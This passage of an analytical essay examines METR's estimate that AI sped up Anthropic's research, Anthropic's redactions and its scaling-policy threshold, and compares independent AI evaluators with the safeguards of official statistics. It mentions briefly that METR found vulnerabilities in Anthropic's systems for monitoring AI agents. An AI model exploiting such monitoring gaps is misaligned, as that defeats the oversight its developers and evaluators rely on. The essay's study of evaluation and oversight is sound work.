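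The unreleased models affected METR's result. METR placed them on the same timeline as the public models by recording the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz thinks that someone with only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

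When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. The first is that the figures understate Anthropic's earlier progress, so the ratio of 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, which would have a similar effect. The second explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then be a poor guide to how fast abilities had been growing, and 1.9 could be more accurate for Anthropic.

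The published ratios alone give good reason to believe that progress had sped up, but little reason to settle on a factor of two. METR's estimate also rests on internal evidence that it could not publish, and it applies only to tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists this restriction among METR's own reasons for thinking it might be overstating the acceleration.

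### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in progress, not its share of all the research. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would still make 1.2 units a year without it. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's report for their forecasts. With the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.2 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and by about 2.1 if it were three.

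Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

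METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company could not develop models 12 times as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for computing power, and many experiments produce nothing useful.

How much AI contributed to the acceleration is harder to check than the acceleration itself. Anyone who obtained the scores could recalculate the slope of the AECI, but no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that a change in training methods initially sped up the progress of Anthropic's models.

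METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion is important for forecasts, but readers can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

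METR's mission is to give early warning of dangerous AI, which could bias it towards finding a substantial acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected one. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR now lists among its staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report gave a lower public estimate. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its products and systems. Anthropic believed that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

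METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

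The small difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed that threshold, but a reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below it.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. It described how much AI speeds up research, which is not quite the same as how much faster the models improve. In METR's rough figures for October, AI's contribution was a factor of about 1.7, still below two, so METR's calculation does not show that Anthropic stated a false number. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic left out its doubts. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

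METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who described the assessment as the work of colleagues, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold by forecast. The reports may have contributed to that decision, though Anthropic cited its forecasts and its rate of progress.

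METR's earlier review had also led to changes. After criticising the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and it published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could compare them. But METR said less then about the evidence Anthropic was withholding. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

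### Evidence that only METR has seen

METR was free to publish its main conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table has gaps because METR could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot earlier in the year. METR's report on that pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wrote that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

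Mowshowitz infers from METR's wording that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the AECI does. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Someone else might therefore have reasonably reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

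Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

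The reason fits the company's public position. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down, and publishing methods that speed up research would undercut that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted without seeing the redacted material.

The argument is weaker when the reader is a legislature that can keep a document secret. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the full text by 4 December or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

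White (2026) replied for Anthropic on the day of the deadline, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the text or the missing information. She gave the same general reason for all the redactions. She accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify and said Anthropic was still assessing that trade-off.

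Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the company. A confidential copy would let the committee check METR's reasoning, which only METR and Anthropic can do now, but the public still could not check it.

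### METR's rules and what it still depends on

METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. The employee rule is stricter than METR's earlier practice. In an undated fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It also conceded there that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

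METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. METR also does not depend financially on any one company's goodwill. Its *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than four times what it received through the Audacious Project in 2024.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. But it can't do this kind of work without access to the company's data, which no donor can provide, and it uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies it assesses.

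The connection grew closer in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

Anthropic also chose its evaluator. Amodei had named METR as a suitable evaluator in his September essay, and METR already knew the company well. Not counting the assessment of acceleration, METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews, tests and evaluations of Anthropic's models and systems, and three of OpenAI's. Long experience with a company makes an evaluator better at spotting what is missing from a report, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose if the company stops cooperating.

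So far METR does not seem to have been lenient with Anthropic. It judged the company's February evidence inadequate, found vulnerabilities in its systems for monitoring agents, and criticised the August report while Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing. It is less clear which result Anthropic would have wanted, because a finding of rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Readers also see only the criticisms METR published, so they cannot know whether it dropped a question or softened a sentence to keep its access.

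METR is also not fully separate from the people who designed the scale. Its technical staff now includes Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of two lead authors on Epoch AI's paper about the method behind both the ECI and the AECI. His knowledge is useful to METR in interpreting the index, whether or not he worked on this assessment. But METR's use of the AECI is not an independent endorsement of the method.

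### What an outsider could have found out

In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect of AI from Anthropic's public figures, giving his own opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done.

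Other METR staff disagreed with him, and public data can do little to settle the question. AI may write longer code than people do, so eight times as many lines may overstate the gain. Even a correct figure for researchers' output wouldn't show how much faster the models improve, because that also depends on computing power and on which experiments succeed.

Nostalgebraist had more success with the public ECI, which showed that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast. But outsiders could not have ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause without the company's compute records. They also could not have learned that the private risk report expressed less confidence than the public one unless Anthropic disclosed it, which it had chosen not to do.

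These discoveries are a strong argument for access, even on Anthropic's terms. Without it, the public would have had only the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" and no reason to doubt it. The redactions are a drawback, but refusing the arrangement would not have made the missing evidence public.

Other steps could reduce the reliance on METR's word. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued in response to the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator with the same data could repeat METR's analysis without publishing any secrets. Anthropic says it is already working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

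Later releases will also provide a partial check. Anthropic put its earlier progress at 13.6 AECI points a year, so double that rate would be about 27 points a year. If the company keeps releasing its best models and they follow that pace, Epoch AI's public index should rise at a similar rate. If the index returns towards the old trend, METR's estimate will look too high, or at least too dependent on a brief period. Neither result would show how much of the progress was due to AI.

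## How official statistics separate measurement from forecasting

Statistical offices regularly publish figures for growth, jobs and prices that test economic forecasts. In Britain and the United States, the people who make the main official forecasts have no say over those figures. Epoch AI and METR each forecast AI progress and also build tests to measure it. The record of official statistics shows what separating the two jobs can and can't prevent.

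### Two countries that divide the work

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures the economy, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has made the official forecasts since 2010. The OBR's *Forecast methodology* describes several rounds of forecasting, each with new data. Tax and benefits officials give advice, but the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee decides which models to use and how to interpret the latest figures. If the committee forecasts growth of 2% and the ONS later measures 1%, the committee has to explain the miss because it can't change the ONS's figure. The OBR publishes forecasts twice a year and later reviews how they turned out. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) includes lessons from the energy price shock of 2022.

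Before 2010, the chancellor's own staff at the Treasury made the forecasts. This left the forecasts open to political manipulation, and they were consistently too optimistic, according to The Week's *How the Office for Budget Responsibility became a lightning rod for criticism*. The 2010 reform took forecasting away from politicians rather than from statisticians. The Treasury no longer produces its own forecasts, but the chancellor can still base policy on assumptions that differ from the OBR's, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*.

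In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures employment and prices, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures economic output. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, forecasts the economy and the budget for lawmakers. The White House publishes its own forecasts, so Americans can compare both sets of forecasts with the same BLS and BEA figures.

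The BLS and the BEA are part of government departments, which could put pressure on them, so the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for their independence. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014) requires statistical agencies to work in an environment "clearly separate and autonomous" from policy-making. They decide what to collect, which methods to use, when to publish and whom to hire. OMB later put these duties into a federal regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024).

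These rules mainly guard against political pressure. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), the international standard, has ten principles, none of which mentions forecasting. Agencies must choose their methods on professional grounds, publish impartially and explain their sources, and they may object when someone misuses their figures. The main aim in official statistics is therefore to separate the people who measure from anyone who would gain from a particular result. That can include a forecaster who has staked a reputation on a number, as well as a minister, a donor or a company.

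### What each safeguard prevents

Without a timetable for releasing statistics, a government could hold back bad figures until after an election or rush out good ones. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), known as Directive 3, requires US agencies to publish each year's release dates in advance. The dates for 2027 were public by the start of October 2026. The directive covers 36 major statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) similarly requires a 12-month calendar and a standard release time, usually 9:30 in the morning. Only the chief statistician can agree to a change of date, and the change must be explained publicly.

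People who see a figure early can trade on it or prepare a flattering interpretation. Under Directive 3, the president receives US figures as soon as they are ready, but no one else can see them more than 30 minutes before publication. Government employees outside the statistical agency originally had to wait an hour after publication before commenting. OMB cut the wait to 30 minutes in February 2024, according to *Fiscal Year 2024 News*, a bulletin on the federal statistical system. British rules also allow some early access, and the science and technology department, DSIT, has a policy for showing ministers and officials the final figures before publication.

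Forecasts need the same protection. In November 2025, outsiders were able to open the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) report on the government's budget before its official release. The OBR called this the worst failure in its history, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. The Treasury no longer makes the official forecasts, but it helps choose the people who do. It was still recruiting Hughes's successor when the OBR published its annual report for 2025–26.

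An agency that keeps its method secret can adjust it until the answer looks right. Publishing the method lets outsiders repeat the calculation or at least judge whether it makes sense. The British code also requires producers to describe possible bias and, where they can, to give a margin of error.

For a monthly or quarterly series, OMB's Directive 3 requires an agency to announce a new method at least three reports before using it. The first report that uses the new method must describe its effect. OMB justified the rule partly on the grounds that forecasters often rely on a consistent series and need time to adjust their models. Under the British code, an office should recalculate older figures with the new method where possible, so that the series stays consistent.

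Early figures are often wrong because some of the data arrive late, so agencies revise them. Directive 3 allows routine revisions only on the regular schedule and requires agencies to label figures as preliminary or revised. If revisions keep going in the same direction, the agency must correct the bias. It must also report on the size and direction of its revisions every three years. An agency that repeatedly published flattering first estimates and quietly lowered them later would break these rules.

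The British code gives chief statisticians authority over methods, content and timing. They can take concerns to a separate regulator, which can also withdraw its accreditation from a statistical series. The 2014 US directive protects an agency's control over its methods and staff but does not restrict the dismissal of the agency's head.

### Offices that do both

Some respected statistical offices also make forecasts. Statistics Norway publishes the national accounts and uses its own models to forecast the Norwegian economy. INSEE, the French statistical office, forecasts growth for the coming quarters and then measures it, so it is in much the same position as METR.

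But INSEE's figures are easier to check against other sources than METR's. The Bank of France forecasts the same growth figures, and economists can compare INSEE's estimates with tax receipts, company accounts and other evidence. If INSEE shaded its first estimates towards its forecasts, its later revisions would tend to move away from the forecasts as fuller data arrived. Anyone with the archived figures could look for that pattern. METR has published too few dated forecasts for a similar check, and few other organisations measure anything like its time horizon.

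The BLS also publishes ten-year employment projections by industry and occupation. This creates little conflict of interest, because changing one month's job count would barely affect whether a projection came true. A forecast of AI models' time horizon at the end of the same year carries a much greater risk of conflict, because a single measurement can determine whether it was right.

Measuring the present also involves some forecasting. The BLS can't survey a firm it doesn't yet know about, so its monthly job count includes a model's estimate for firms that have just opened or closed. Tax records later let it correct the count. METR's estimates of how long people would need for its longest tasks also stand in for missing data, but METR doesn't later receive records it could use to correct them.

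### Argentina after 2007

A statistical series can fail even when no forecaster interferes with it, as happened in Argentina. Inflation had become a political embarrassment there by 2006. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the statistical office, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested the official figures against supermarket prices from the internet.

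Software visited the websites of large supermarkets every day from October 2007 to March 2011 and recorded the price of every product. Cavallo combined the prices into indexes, using the official weights for each category where he could. He also built indexes for four other countries to check whether prices from a single supermarket could track official inflation.

| Country | Average annual inflation, online prices | Average annual inflation, official figures |
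|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The online indexes for Brazil and Colombia also came close to the official averages. Only Argentina's was far off. The gap remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket, only the goods under price controls, or a fixed basket of basic foods. Official figures put extreme poverty at 2.5% of the population in early 2011, while his prices implied 6.7%.

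Argentina's official inflation rate still rose and fell at about the same times as the online rate. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online inflation rate each day, and he suspected that someone was simply altering the final totals. A series can therefore rise and fall at the right times even if its growth rate is badly wrong. If a tester reported only a third of the true growth rate of AI time horizons, a doubling time of 3.6 months would appear as almost 11 months.

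The government threatened economists who published rival estimates with large fines and prison. It could not stop Cavallo's project, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected the prices remotely. Later, in February 2013, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its price and output data. Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* (2013) reproduces the statement.

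The independence of INDEC, Argentina's statistics office, is in question again. The office postponed a new inflation index, and its head, Marco Lavagna, left. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei disputed INDEC's figures on economic activity in September 2026. According to Camarano's *Del festejo al cuestionamiento del INDEC*, Milei had earlier cited INDEC's figures in support of his record, but began to question the activity series when it showed a decline. This shows how easily a government's respect for a statistic can depend on the result, though it is not evidence of manipulation.

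### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and claimed the numbers were rigged. He offered no evidence, and none has appeared since, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026).

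The BLS had followed the published procedure for revisions, and the Congressional Budget Office, not the BLS, made Congress's economic forecasts. McEntarfer was still accused of wrongdoing, partly because of revisions that a careful statistical office has to make.

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) estimated the economic cost of the lost trust, using an index that counts newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty. The index averaged 127 points (50%) higher in the week after the dismissal than in the week before. Other news explained much of the increase, including the job revisions and a resignation at the Federal Reserve. After adjusting for this, they attributed 22 points to the dismissal. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they estimated the lost output at roughly $20 billion, compared with an annual BLS budget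 of $704 million.

The $20 billion figure is a rough estimate. Bloom and colleagues calculated the dismissal's share of the increase from the number of articles about uncertainty that also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, and some of those articles were probably about the jobs report rather than the dismissal. Another method attributed 83 points to the dismissal, almost four times as many. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, also has a professional interest in showing that the agency is valuable. But even a tenth of the estimated loss would be nearly three times the agency's budget.

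Other safeguards continued to work. The BLS kept reporting job losses and rising inflation under an acting head. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from the agency, on 7 August 2026, hours after the BLS published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the public would hear about it in advance.

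But independence doesn't guarantee enough money or staff. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. During a government shutdown the previous autumn, the agency could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so for the first time in its history it had no figure to publish.

### The same safeguards at Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI and METR are private organisations with no legal duty to follow any of these rules, but they follow some of them.

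| Safeguard | Official statistics | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Public up to a year ahead | Results appear as tests finish | Results appear as tests finish, with no promise to cover every model |
| Early access | Limited, often to minutes | Developers can learn the results of pre-release tests first | Developers can learn the results of pre-release tests first |
| Published methods | Public | Index code public, most FrontierMath problems private | Analysis code public, about 85% of TH1.1 tasks private |
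| Changes to the series | Three reports' notice in the US | A month between the notice of errors in FrontierMath and version 2 | Old and new estimates together for seven models when TH1.1 appeared |
| Freedom from pressure | Legal and professional rules, but governments can dismiss some chiefs | Disclosure of industry funding, heavy reliance on one donor | No money from AI companies, reliance on their models and data |

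Epoch AI and METR follow official statistical practice most closely in publishing their methods. Their private tasks make it hard for outsiders to check their results, but statistical offices keep survey answers confidential too. Both groups also explain most of their changes at length.

Release dates are the easiest area in which these groups could move closer to official statistics. Developers don't release models on a fixed schedule, so METR can't promise a result on a particular date. But it could promise to publish every result within a set number of weeks of starting the test, whatever the outcome. Epoch AI could publish a dated edition of its index each month, which would give forecasters a fixed figure to predict and make later revisions easy to see.

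Early access to test results deserves more attention than it gets, because the results can now affect the value of companies. Nothing suggests that Epoch AI has used its results to trade its AI and semiconductor stocks, but it could easily adopt and publish a rule against trading before a release. Staff who see unpublished results could also agree not to bet on them or make public forecasts about them.

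### Separate organisations, separate teams or outside checks

The cleanest way to follow Britain's example would be for one organisation to run the tests and another to forecast the trend. The forecaster would have no influence over the results, and the testers could report a slowdown without contradicting a colleague's forecast.

Separating measurement from forecasting would change less in AI than in economics, because so few people do the work. Staff move between the same few groups, and one donor might fund both the measurers and the forecasters. The measurers would also still depend on AI companies for access to models. Anthropic made the redactions in METR's assessment of the company, and moving METR's forecasters to a separate organization would not have restored the removed text.

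Separate teams within one organisation would be cheaper. METR could bar anyone who has published a forecast of the time horizon from estimating task lengths or reviewing suspicious runs, and its forecasters could see new results only when the public does. METR already had some separation of this kind in Cotra's case, and a written rule would let readers rely on it. Readers would still have to trust METR to enforce the rule, and both teams would still share an employer with an interest in the result.

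Outside replication is the best protection against a false number, whatever its cause. Cavallo showed that INDEC's figures were implausible by using public prices, without inside knowledge of the agency. It was just as important that his method gave the right answer in four other countries. An AI tester could do the same by writing its own long tasks, checking that they reproduce METR's undisputed horizons for older models, and then using them to measure the newest models.

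Such a project would cost far more than collecting supermarket prices, because someone has to write the tasks, time people on them and pay for the models' computing. If METR published its private tasks to make this easier, developers could train on them. METR could instead lend the tasks to a second tester under a confidentiality agreement. That would catch errors in running and scoring the tests, but only a separate set of tasks could show whether METR's choice of tasks had distorted the trend.

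For now, separate teams for measurement and forecasting, along with outside replication, look like a better use of money than separating the two completely. An internal rule to keep the teams apart costs almost nothing. Outside replication would also catch honest mistakes, which have so far done more visible damage to these series than bias has.

### Measures that are still changing

There is a good argument against copying official statistics too closely. Economists settled the basic definitions of unemployment and national output decades ago, while METR replaced its task set twice in 2026. Giving three reports' notice of a change would be too slow when a test can saturate within weeks. Forecasters also often know best what needs measuring, and METR's time horizon came about this way.

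National accounts began in a similar way. During the Second World War, James Meade and Richard Stone produced Britain's first official estimates inside the government, with support from John Maynard Keynes at the Treasury, to plan how to pay for the war without runaway inflation. A rule that kept planners and forecasters away from measurement might have delayed such useful statistics.

A new measure can have safeguards before its definition is settled. The British code has a temporary label, "official statistics in development", for series that an office is still testing with users. The office has to mark them clearly and describe its plans. METR's time horizon fits that description well, and a similar label would warn people who share the chart that its scale may change.

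Forecasters can also influence what an office measures without running the measurement. The British code requires producers of statistics to ask users which questions matter most, but statisticians still decide on the methods. AI forecasters could similarly ask for longer tasks or wider coverage. The argument from novelty is therefore a good reason to involve forecasters in designing new tests, but a much weaker reason to let them score the results.

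### Proposals for public measurement

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor the abilities and effects of AI systems. This would add a public source of data without replacing the work of private groups. Anthropic's recent proposals rely more on independent evaluators inside AI companies.

A public body could offer steadier funding, and a legislature could give that body a right to data that METR has to negotiate for. The nearest candidate in the UK is the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. But it is part of DSIT, the department responsible for AI policy, and it has helped fund METR. It would need much clearer autonomy from the ministers who promote and regulate AI to meet the standard that OMB set for American statistical agencies.

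Argentina and the BLS show the danger of relying on a public body alone. A government that has promised an AI boom, or promised to prevent an AI disaster, would want the measurements to show a particular trend. It would find a convenient official figure harder to sustain if Epoch AI and METR kept competing with the public body.

Epoch AI and METR could already join a voluntary scheme that the Office for Statistics Regulation runs for producers outside official statistics who want to apply its code. The scheme encourages members to publish a statement explaining how they meet each principle, such as openness about when they release data and why they revise it. Joining would give outsiders specific promises to hold the two groups to, though it would not give the groups the standing of a national statistical office.
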